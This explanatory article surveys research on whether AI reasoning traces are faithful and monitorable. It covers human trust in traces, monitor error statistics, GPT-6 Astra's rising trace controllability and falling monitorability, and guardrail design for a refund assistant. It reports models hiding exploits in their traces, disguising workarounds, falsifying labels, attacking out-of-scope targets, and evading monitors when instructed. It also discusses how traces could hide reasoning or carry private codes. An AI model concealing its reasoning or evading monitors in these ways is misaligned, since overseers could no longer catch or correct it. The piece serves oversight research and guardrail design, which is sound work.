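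To estimate how common the mistake is, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent arXiv papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. Software picked out the four most relevant passages of each paper, and GPT-4o sorted the papers into three groups. In 244 papers, the "almost 25%" that Barez and colleagues report, the researchers claimed that chain of thought made their own model or dataset interpretable. Another 34 only described chain of thought as interpretable in general, and 722 did neither. When Barez and colleagues sorted 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83.

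But a researcher can call a model "interpretable" in passing without any claim depending on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a revision under the same title, therefore asked which claims would fail if traces turned out to be unfaithful. By that standard, 18.6% of the papers had a method that relied on faithful traces, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and another 3.1% relied on them for safety or deployment, for a total of 21.7%.

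Even this share may be too high. In a new hand check of 100 random papers, GPT-4o put 10 papers in these two groups that the human annotator did not. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 there, so nearly half of those labels were wrong. The true share could be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers, which isn't reported. The 3.1% figure matters most for guardrails, and it describes research papers rather than companies.

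Still, it is easy to find work that assumes a model's written reasoning gives its real reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, lists chain-of-thought prompting among methods for interpreting language models and says it should be "adequately faithful". It then cites studies in which the written reasoning did not give the real reasons.

The best reply to Barez and colleagues is that they ask too much of a trace. A short text can't list every cause, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, and on hard tasks the written steps are part of the computation. In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist complained in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that people were moving from the true claim that traces aren't always accurate to not even asking what they could learn from one.

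Barez and colleagues accept much of this. Their revision encourages people to keep using traces for communication and monitoring, and to judge faithfulness task by task. The remaining dispute is about who has to supply the evidence. People also invent reasons for their decisions, as psychologists have known since the 1970s, and we still accept their explanations. Barez and colleagues answer that others can check a person's account against documents, and that training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of what it writes. They seem right about the burden of proof. If the shop tells a customer why it refused a refund and its only source is the trace, it needs evidence that this particular trace gives the real reason, not just that traces are often useful.

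Readers can also misjudge a trace that is part of the computation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in a preregistered study with 80 university graduates. They took traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved easy math problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as influential. Participants had to pick the influential sentence out of four and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

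In a sample question about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options states this distance, but removing it has no effect, while removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" does have an effect.

This result is easy to overstate. The problem also gave the 60 metres, so the model could do without the sentence that repeated it, and a participant who picked that sentence had still understood the arithmetic. Finding the one sentence that mattered is also harder than noticing a bad plan. But an auditor who claims that a particular line in a trace led to the refund is making the same kind of judgment that these participants got wrong.

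### Taking a clean trace for clearance

A hypothetical example shows how weak a clean trace may be as evidence of safety. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and that the harm is visible in the trace in 40 of them. The monitor flags 90% of those 40, none of the other 60, and 1% of the harmless sessions.

| Sessions | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the trace shows it | 36 | 4 | 40 |
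| Harmful, and the trace doesn't show it | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,035 | 98,965 | 100,000 |

The monitor misses 64 of the 100 harmful sessions. A developer who had tested it only on traces that show the harm would expect it to miss 10.

To get the risk that remains after a clean result, let $\pi$ be the share of sessions that are harmful, $D$ the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and $F$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. Then

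$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-D)}{\pi(1-D) + (1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.001, $D$ is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and $F$ is 0.01. The risk was 1 in 1,000 before the monitor ran, and the result is 64 in 98,965, or about 1 in 1,550. The developer with the misleading test would estimate about 1 in 9,900.

A flag gives the shop much more information than a clean result does. About one flagged session in 29 is harmful, roughly 35 times the original rate, whereas a clean result lowers the risk by only about a third. The monitor is well worth running for the 36 harmful sessions it catches, but it is a mistake to treat the 98,965 unflagged sessions as cleared.

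Experience won't correct this mistake quickly. A clean verdict is right 99.94% of the time, mostly because nearly all sessions are harmless. If the manager thoroughly reviewed 100 sessions with clean verdicts, they would have a 94% chance of finding nothing wrong, and would probably trust the monitor more afterward. They would need to review about 1,070 such sessions to have an even chance of finding a harmful one.

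A better monitor wouldn't help much either. If it caught all 40 sessions in which the trace shows the harm, the risk after a clean result would still be about 1 in 1,650. If 80 of the 100 traces showed the harm, the risk with the same monitor would fall to about 1 in 3,500.

### Trusting a score from other conditions

The developer's 90% was accurate for the traces in the test. The error came from applying it to sessions the test had left out. Other differences between test and use can make such a figure just as misleading. For instance, in Duzan and Stickland's tests on everyday choices, the monitor caught far fewer influences when the prompt no longer told the model to hide them.

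Even the wording of the monitor's instructions can matter this much. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had models look for errors in step-by-step explanations of moral judgments. The researchers had removed an important premise from some of the explanations.

| Instructions to the model | Missing premises caught | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
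| A generic question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.25 |
| A list of error types | 79% | 20% | 0.63 |
| A question about missing premises | 90% | 50% | 0.45 |

With the generic question, the model detected omissions no better than chance, by the measure Guan and colleagues use for monitors. The wording made little difference to how well it caught contradictions and invented details. A developer who tested only on those would have seen good scores with any of the instructions and wouldn't have learned that the monitor was nearly useless for omissions.

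### Counting a monitor that isn't reading everything

A monitor also can't catch anything in a session it never reads. If harmful sessions are spread evenly, the share it catches is

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{disclosure} \times \text{detection}$$

Coverage is the share of sessions that the monitor reads, disclosure is the share of harmful sessions in which the trace shows the harm, and detection is the share of those that the monitor flags. If the shop's monitor reads half of the sessions, it catches 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18% of the harmful ones. Most published tests measure only how well a monitor does on the traces it receives, so they can't reveal a coverage gap like the one before the Hugging Face break-in.

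The alert log won't show the gap either, because an unread session produces no alerts, just like a harmless one. The unread session's risk is still 1 in 1,000, and it may be higher if the shop has just started using the assistant for something new and nobody has connected the monitor to that use yet.

### Do people trust an answer more when they see reasoning?

In theory, anyone can make these four errors. To find out whether visible reasoning misleads people, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who don't.

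Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran such a comparison with raw traces. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight very hard entrance-exam problems in math, physics and chemistry, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers.

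| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted correct ones considerably more often. On these figures the trace did some good, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

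However, the trace did not help participants catch wrong answers, which is a reviewer's job. Those who saw it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The table suggests that arguments on both sides might help, but each percentage rests on about 100 judgments from 25 people, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues don't give significance tests with these results.

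Participants also rated how well the material helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgments. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right in 66.7% of their judgments. So feeling that they understood the trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the errors, since people may call a trace helpful because they already believe the answer.

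### Do people notice flaws in the reasoning?

Park and colleagues put the same question to people as to models. Each of 800 online workers saw one moral scenario with a picture, a verdict, and a step-by-step explanation. The workers reported whether the explanation contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
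|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants caught most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less when these were present. They were much worse at catching missing premises, which were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models. Some participants may have noticed a missing premise but thought it too obvious to need stating.

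The 39.4% figure is probably optimistic for the omissions that worry an auditor. In these scenarios, a careful reader could find what was missing by comparing the explanation with the picture and the text. But if a customer got a refund because they mentioned a lawyer, and the trace cites only the order's age, the argument is still complete and the reader has no particular reason to suspect that mentioning the lawyer affected the decision.

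Participants who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations, while those who spotted one gave 1.99. Again, the direction of causation is unclear. Missing the error may have kept trust high, or people who trusted the system may have checked less carefully.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. With hedged wording, 50.4% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral and 40.5% for confident wording. Tone had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. These rates seem to cover sound as well as flawed explanations, because they are lower than the average for flawed ones, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing premises, which suggests that confident wording did make real errors harder to notice.

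Every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have trusted the system less without one. The researchers also prompted a model to write the explanations in clear, orderly steps. They were much tidier than a raw trace and closer to the summaries that customers of the large providers receive.

A tidy trace may itself create false confidence. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning on the same kinds of problems in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step text. The popular formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and people tended to trust them without wanting to check. A team that chose a display by asking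 its reviewers which they liked best could therefore make their reviews less accurate.

### What other studies of trust can and can't add

Visible thinking also changes how people feel about a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants discussed a personal problem with a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive thinking, thinking that stressed expertise, or none. The display affected how warm, empathetic and competent the chatbot seemed, and participants found the chatbot less engaging without it. The researchers chose what kind of thinking to display, so the impression of competence came partly from presentation. They measured impressions, but people can like a chatbot without following its advice.

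People may also rely on AI heavily before they see any reasoning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments on advice from language models. In one, participants relied on the advice 83% of the time from the first trial. Reliance came close to chance only when participants were already confident in their own answer and feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful. When trust starts this high, a trace can add little to it. Without a group that sees only the answer, researchers could easily attribute to the trace confidence that people would have had anyway.

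Much of the common belief that explanations create false trust comes from research that didn't involve reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same for language models' explanations on general-knowledge questions, although people relied less on wrong answers when they also saw sources or inconsistencies. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones.

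Raw traces may not have the same effect. They are longer and full of false starts, and participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated them as helpful only 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a one-sided argument written afterwards. The older findings probably apply better to trace summaries and guard rationales, which are short, fluent and usually support one conclusion.

### No evidence yet from deployed systems

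The participants in these experiments were mostly online workers. They judged exam problems or moral scenarios, and a mistake cost them at most a small bonus. None of the experiments studied people who review refunds, loans or agent actions for a living, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure reliance in decisions with real consequences. Trained reviewers might do better because they know the policy and can open the order record, or worse because they see hundreds of traces a day, nearly all of them harmless.

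There also seems to be no published case of a company reviewer approving something harmful because a trace looked convincing. The Hugging Face incident is evidence of a gap in coverage, and the warnings staff misjudged there came from network security tools, not traces. The lack of published cases isn't good evidence that the problem is rare. Companies have little reason to publish such cases, and they might not recognise one, since a reviewer who accepts a false explanation has no reason to report it.

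The shop could collect some of the missing evidence itself by having staff review old refunds again. It would choose refunds whose outcome it has since established from payment records, including some improper ones. A randomly chosen half of the reviewers would see the order record and the trace summary, and the rest would see only the record. If the reviewers who saw the summaries approved more of the improper refunds, the shop would have evidence that the summaries were doing harm.

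## What makes traces more or less informative as models change?

A monitor that works well on one model's traces may do worse on the next model's. If the shop moves its refund assistant to a newer model that writes less of its reasoning, the monitor may catch fewer bad refunds even if the monitor is unchanged. To anticipate such problems, developers track how much each new model can do without writing any reasoning, as well as its controllability, which is its ability to shape the content of its trace when instructed to.

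### Having to write, and being able to disguise it

Math problems like those of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suit the first measurement because a model that has to reply with a single number can't move its working into the answer. Researchers can state the result as a time horizon, which is how many minutes a skilled person needs for problems that the model solves 50% of the time.

Researchers measure controllability by giving a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its trace, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, and counting how often it complies. A model that can do this might also be able to leave out a fact that a monitor looks for.

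A model that scores low on both has to write out any complicated plan and can't easily disguise it. A model that scores high on both may still write out its plans, but only from habit.

Both are proxies for monitorability, and either can mislead. A new assistant might be able to split the $900 refund into five parts without writing anything down, but if it still writes out the plan, the monitor has as much evidence as before. A very short time horizon does not protect against behaviour that takes no planning, such as favouring customers who mention lawyers.

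Controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its traces, is also an imperfect measure of how informative those traces are. A model that follows an instruction to reason in lowercase can still write out a fraudulent plan that people can read, and a model that can rewrite its traces may never have a reason to. Low controllability doesn't guarantee informative traces either, because training can make them less informative even when the model can't control them on request.

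### Low scores in March 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) describes a test of 13 reasoning models on CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that the researchers built. Each task takes a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a software repair, and adds one instruction about the trace. The instruction might be to avoid certain keywords or to add a given word to every sentence.

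Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% of traces across the models. The models often understood the instruction, since they wrote in the trace that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it.

In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains tapered off at the largest sizes. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning also reduced it in the one run that OpenAI describes, where a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on math. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

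OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point, but said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to report controllability in its system cards, which describe the testing of each new model, as an early warning.

The March result may have been too reassuring even at the time. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its traces than any other model available in October, and that nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Its score is above the March study's maximum of 15.4%, so that study must have left the model out or tested it differently.

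### GPT-6 Astra's control over its traces

The early warning came within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives new scores on the question-answering part of CoT-Control. Long traces are harder to control, and Astra's traces tend to be short, so a plain average would exaggerate the difference between models. OpenAI therefore compared traces of similar length. These are the scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

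| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The rise began before Astra, since Sol complied more than nine times as often as GPT-5.5. Astra's increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight instruction types. AISI, which tested Astra for OpenAI, got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two sets of scores differ too much to quote either as the model's controllability, but both show a large increase.

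In one task, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating between capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether and how to follow this instruction, but didn't follow it. Sol switched mostly to symbols, apparently to avoid having to alternate letters. Astra wrote out the derivation in alternating letters from the first word. All three got the right answer.

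Another task was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol named William Clark, a member of Ronald Reagan's cabinet, in their traces. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then answered correctly. Its trace gave no information about how it reached that answer.

But the question only requires recalling a name, so Astra didn't need its trace and could write anything in it. It has less freedom on a problem that it has to work through in writing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. OpenAI also found that Astra's gain in controllability went along with its gain in reasoning without a trace. This is probably partly because a model that can do more tasks without a trace can control what its trace says on more tasks.

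### Harder problems without written reasoning

Astra could also do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers this setting, but the ability still matters when Astra does write a trace, because it can leave out steps that an older model would have had to write.

AISI estimated Astra's time horizon on competition math at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. The institute's December estimates were 40 minutes for Astra and 6 minutes for Sol. The horizon grew about ninefold by the first comparison and sevenfold by the second.

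In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. Taylor and colleagues have since tracked the properties that make models monitorable in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. In December, they reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Their finding is more credible because AISI doesn't sell models and made its prediction in advance.

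### What happened to monitoring itself

Both proxies pointed to a decline. OpenAI tested whether monitors also did worse, using Guan and colleagues' evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Nobody gave the models a reason to avoid the monitor in these tests.

| What the monitor read | Its score on Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| The trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap on long traces |
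| Actions and answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly so. Guan and colleagues had already found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap in monitorability largely closed on three of the tests, including one on sabotage and one on coding tasks with no honest solution.

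In some tests, longer traces were no more informative. These included a test of destructive actions and one that added a patient's opinion to a health question. In the health test, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of it.

On the same health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra. Young found the reverse in open-weight models, whose traces often mentioned hints that their answers left out. A team that has learned where such influences show up in one model can't assume they will show up in the same place in the next.

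Astra's wording had also changed. In short traces from the impossible coding tasks, it often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, whereas Sol had written more plainly about getting around the restriction. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the effect on a monitor may be much the same, since monitors tend to pass traces that sound innocent.

The better scores from actions and answers should be discounted somewhat. On a test of whether agents ask for confirmation, Sol's lower score came mostly from two missed cases. On the sabotage test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done. But the clearer answers on health questions were a real improvement.

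Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes Astra as "better at avoiding monitoring". That fits separate tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid its monitors and it sometimes succeeded. In ordinary conditions, the main problem was that Astra wrote shorter traces. OpenAI got longer ones by raising the model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering, and customers can raise it too. If the shop did so, OpenAI's monitor should have more reasoning to examine, though the shop would pay for the extra tokens and still wouldn't see the raw trace.

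The shop might not get a summary either. When AISI ran Astra on long simulated cyberattacks through the customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. AISI had planned to rely on such summaries for its own monitoring, and it warned that the missing summaries could undermine oversight if the problem continued after release.

AISI could read the raw traces in other tests and found them generally understandable. They were more compressed than those of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more unclear phrases, though some of these would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI also saw early signs that traces became harder to read later in a long task, when an agent's monitor would often need them.

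### Can better behaviour make up for worse monitoring?

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed that the model followed security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A drop in flags is ambiguous when monitorability also drops. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave in 100 sessions, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's and 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better.

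That probably isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious even without a reasoning trace, and other evidence for better behaviour doesn't depend on traces. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. Checking whether a label is false doesn't require reading the model's reasoning. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100.

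In 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting, Astra's traces mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. If future models stop writing such remarks, evaluators will have a harder time telling whether a model that behaves well in a test would also do so in real use.

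AISI's tests also show that Astra's traces remain useful. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. AISI examined a group of runs that were especially likely to lead to such attacks, and Astra had considered the scope in its trace in every one. It often asked the user for permission and sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated reply. In some of those cases, its trace noted that the reply was automated. A log of its actions would have recorded the question, the reply and the attack, but not that Astra had identified the reply as automated rather than as permission from a person.

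If later models decline as much as Astra did, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond a limit it doesn't name unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### What drives the two properties

In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study of where these changes come from. It examined four parts of model development and found that each could push one of the proxies in the wrong direction.

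| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | More reasoning without a trace |
| Some changes to the architecture | More reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text that models generated | Can increase controllability |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does so. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

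$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4.

Models that predict text better can plausibly also do more reasoning without writing it out. For example, to predict the 408 on a web page that contains "17 × 24 = 408" without any working, a model has to multiply within a few passes through the network. Pretraining rewards that ability wherever people have written down a result and left out the steps.

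In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to models that can do more without a trace, and urges other laboratories to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. The correlation doesn't isolate perplexity as the cause, since newer models also differ in size, data and design. But if the relationship holds, developers can't keep traces informative simply by leaving them alone during reinforcement learning, because some of the loss would come from lowering perplexity, which is one of the main goals of pretraining.

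### Did Astra's architecture matter?

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, *The Information* reported that the model had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the concern in terms of depth, or how far a model can think in a single step. A model with more depth can reason further before it has to write anything down.

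draganover describes Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. Such a network runs the same layers several times before producing a token, which gives it more depth without more layers. This would weaken the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text, because each pass could contain a longer chain. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

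Reports of the looped design remain unconfirmed. In the system card, OpenAI mentions architectural changes only to say it is quite confident they don't account for the rise in controllability. But Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, so a new design could have contributed to Astra's longer time horizon even if OpenAI is right about controllability.

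### Reinforcement learning can go either way

The November finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, in which OLMo lost nearly all of its control as it trained. OpenAI noticed the same reversal in Astra. Unlike the company's earlier models, Astra became more controllable during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model, but it was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them.

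One possible explanation is that the OLMo run rewarded only math, while a commercial model also learns to follow many kinds of instructions and may apply this skill to its traces. Nobody has shown this. For now, a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning will keep controllability low, and would have to measure it at several points during each training run.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run that did put pressure on traces and wasn't part of any released model. When the model exploited flaws in its tasks, it didn't mention doing so in 11.2% of cases at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end. Over the run, signs of exploitation in its solutions became 26% more common, while words related to exploitation became 61% less common. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning its exploits about as often as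 before, so the pressure is the likely cause.

Pachocki and colleagues conclude from the two proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. They acknowledge that this forecast rests on imperfect measures. The results from Astra support it, because both proxies rose and monitors that read its traces did worse, but one model can't establish how closely the proxies and monitor performance move together. Whether the forecast is right matters a great deal to OpenAI, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

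### Training traces to carry information

Developers might be able to reverse some of the decline. Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage at the end of training that rewards a model for traces that are informative about its own output. They measure this with the mutual information between the trace $Z$ and the output $O$, given the prompt $X$:

$$I(O;Z|X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(O|X,Z)}{p(O|X)}\right]$$

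The fraction is the output's probability given the trace divided by its probability without the trace, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many cases. Suppose the assistant sends a refund to a new card, which it does in 10% of similar cases. If its trace mentions the new card, a reader who knows the model well might raise the probability of that refund to 90%. The trace then contributes log 9, or about 2.2. A trace that mentions only the order's age leaves the probability at 10% and contributes nothing.

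This avoids the problem Baker and colleagues ran into when they penalised suspicious traces. Nobody labels traces as good or bad, and the training uses no monitor, so the model can't earn a reward by learning to evade one.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose traces they had made less informative. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another was trained against a monitor, and the third was trained on artificial documents. The method improved monitoring for all three. The improvement for the model that compressed its reasoning is encouraging because Astra's traces also lost much of their value by getting shorter.

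They also tried this training on models with undamaged traces. Afterward, monitors and activation probes predicted unsafe answers better, and the traces were more relevant to the final answer. The traces and outputs also became more consistent with each other in every setting.

The improvement was only partial, because after retraining, the coding model that had trained against a monitor still hid roughly half of its remaining cheating.

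The mathematics also has a limit, because the reward covers information that a monitor doesn't need. A model could earn part of the reward by writing the refund's exact amount in every trace and never mentioning the card. It could in principle also earn the reward with a private code, because a code that predicts the output is informative to anyone who can read it. The better results with real monitors suggest that neither problem dominated in these experiments, but a developer would have to keep testing with a separate monitor to make sure.

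Only someone who can train the model can use this method, so the shop would have to wait for its provider to apply it. It's also unclear how well the method would work on a model like Astra. If a model needs its trace, the reward encourages it to write down steps it has to take anyway. But if it can reach the answer without writing those steps, the reward has to create a habit of writing them, which later training could undo.

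## How should a guardrail use a trace that is only partial evidence?

The shop can't retrain its provider's model, so it has to design its guardrail around the traces or summaries it gets. Because these can omit so much, the safest design lets a trace raise suspicion but never lower it.

Let $a$ be the result of the checks on an action, where 0 means allow, 1 means hold for a person, and 2 means block. Let $t$ be the trace monitor's result, which can only be 0 or 1. Then

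$$\text{decision} = \max(a, t)$$

If the action check blocks a refund, the decision is 2 whatever the trace contains. If the action check allows the refund but the monitor finds something suspicious in the trace, the decision is 1. If the monitor finds nothing, the decision is $a$, so a clean trace has no effect.

### Suspicion justifies a review

A flag from a trace monitor can raise the estimated odds of harm many times over, while a clean result may barely lower them. Innocent-sounding reasoning can also mislead a monitor into clearing harmful behavior. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists this as a documented monitoring failure and cites Anthropic's review of recent cybersecurity incidents.

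The shop should therefore have its monitor judge the refund first without the trace, then with it, and keep the more suspicious verdict. This requires a second call to the monitor. It also means that a trace can't clear an odd action, even when it explains the action correctly. If the agent refunds a 45-day-old order because a manager approved an exception, the guardrail will still stop the refund. The shop can fix this by having the action check look for the approval in the order record, but until then a few honest customers will have to wait for their refunds.

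The trace result can trigger at most a "hold" for human review, because traces contain ideas that the model later drops. An agent that considers breaking the policy and decides against it has done nothing wrong, and a reviewer can usually see that, but these reviews take time.

Anthropic uses a different model-written signal in much the same way. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to assess the conversation's safety. Claude returns the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, which may be wrong. Because the signal misses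 22% of those conversations, the absence of a flag is a poor reason to clear one, but the signal is a good way to decide what people should read first. Anthropic treats it as one layer among several.

### Permissions that don't depend on the trace

An action check should reach the same verdict with or without the trace, because the tool call carries out the action, such as a money transfer. As AISI notes, an agent with more access can do more harm, so the easiest protection is often to give it less access.

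If the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and the payment software looks up the original card, the agent can't send money to another card, however good its argument for doing so. Limits work better on totals than on single refunds. With a $200 limit per refund, an agent can still pay out $900 in five refunds of $180, which a $200 limit on each customer's total refunds over 30 days would prevent.

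These rules inconvenience some honest customers, who need help from staff if their original card has expired or if they return several expensive things in a month. Fixed rules also can't determine whether a lamp really arrived broken, so the agent has to judge that from a photo and a message. Its reasoning may give the shop new information when it makes judgments like this.

### When there is no readable trace

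The sample check in NVIDIA's guide approved the reasoning whenever the trace was missing. To avoid that mistake, a trace monitor needs a third verdict, "not assessed", besides "flagged" and "not flagged". The operator then has to decide in advance what the guardrail does when a trace is not assessed.

Holding every such refund would be cautious, but it may take more staff time than a shop has. Up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing in some of AISI's tests. At that rate, a shop with 2,000 refunds a month would have 1,600 to review, which would take about 267 hours at ten minutes each. It would be more practical to pay refunds of up to $100 on the action checks alone and hold larger ones for a person to review. The shop would have to accept that nobody monitors the reasoning behind these small refunds. It should at least count those marked "not assessed", since a sudden rise may be the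 first sign that the provider has changed something.

A guardrail should review a suspicious summary as it would a suspicious raw trace, but a clean summary is even weaker evidence of safety than a clean raw trace, because the summariser may have left out the relevant line. The guardrail should treat encrypted or garbled text as missing, since a monitor that can only answer yes or no will return a verdict even on text it can't read.

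For refunds on hold, the shop could also question the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that detection improved when a model was asked follow-up questions and the monitor was given its reasoning about them. But the agent writes those answers after its decision, and a shop using a large provider's model would see at most a summary of the new reasoning. A reviewer can use the answers to decide what to look up, but the shop shouldn't release the refund based on them.

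### Separate records of traces, actions and verdicts

If the shop's log contains only "refund approved, reasoning checked", an auditor can't tell whether the monitor read a raw trace, a summary or nothing. For each refund the shop should store separately:

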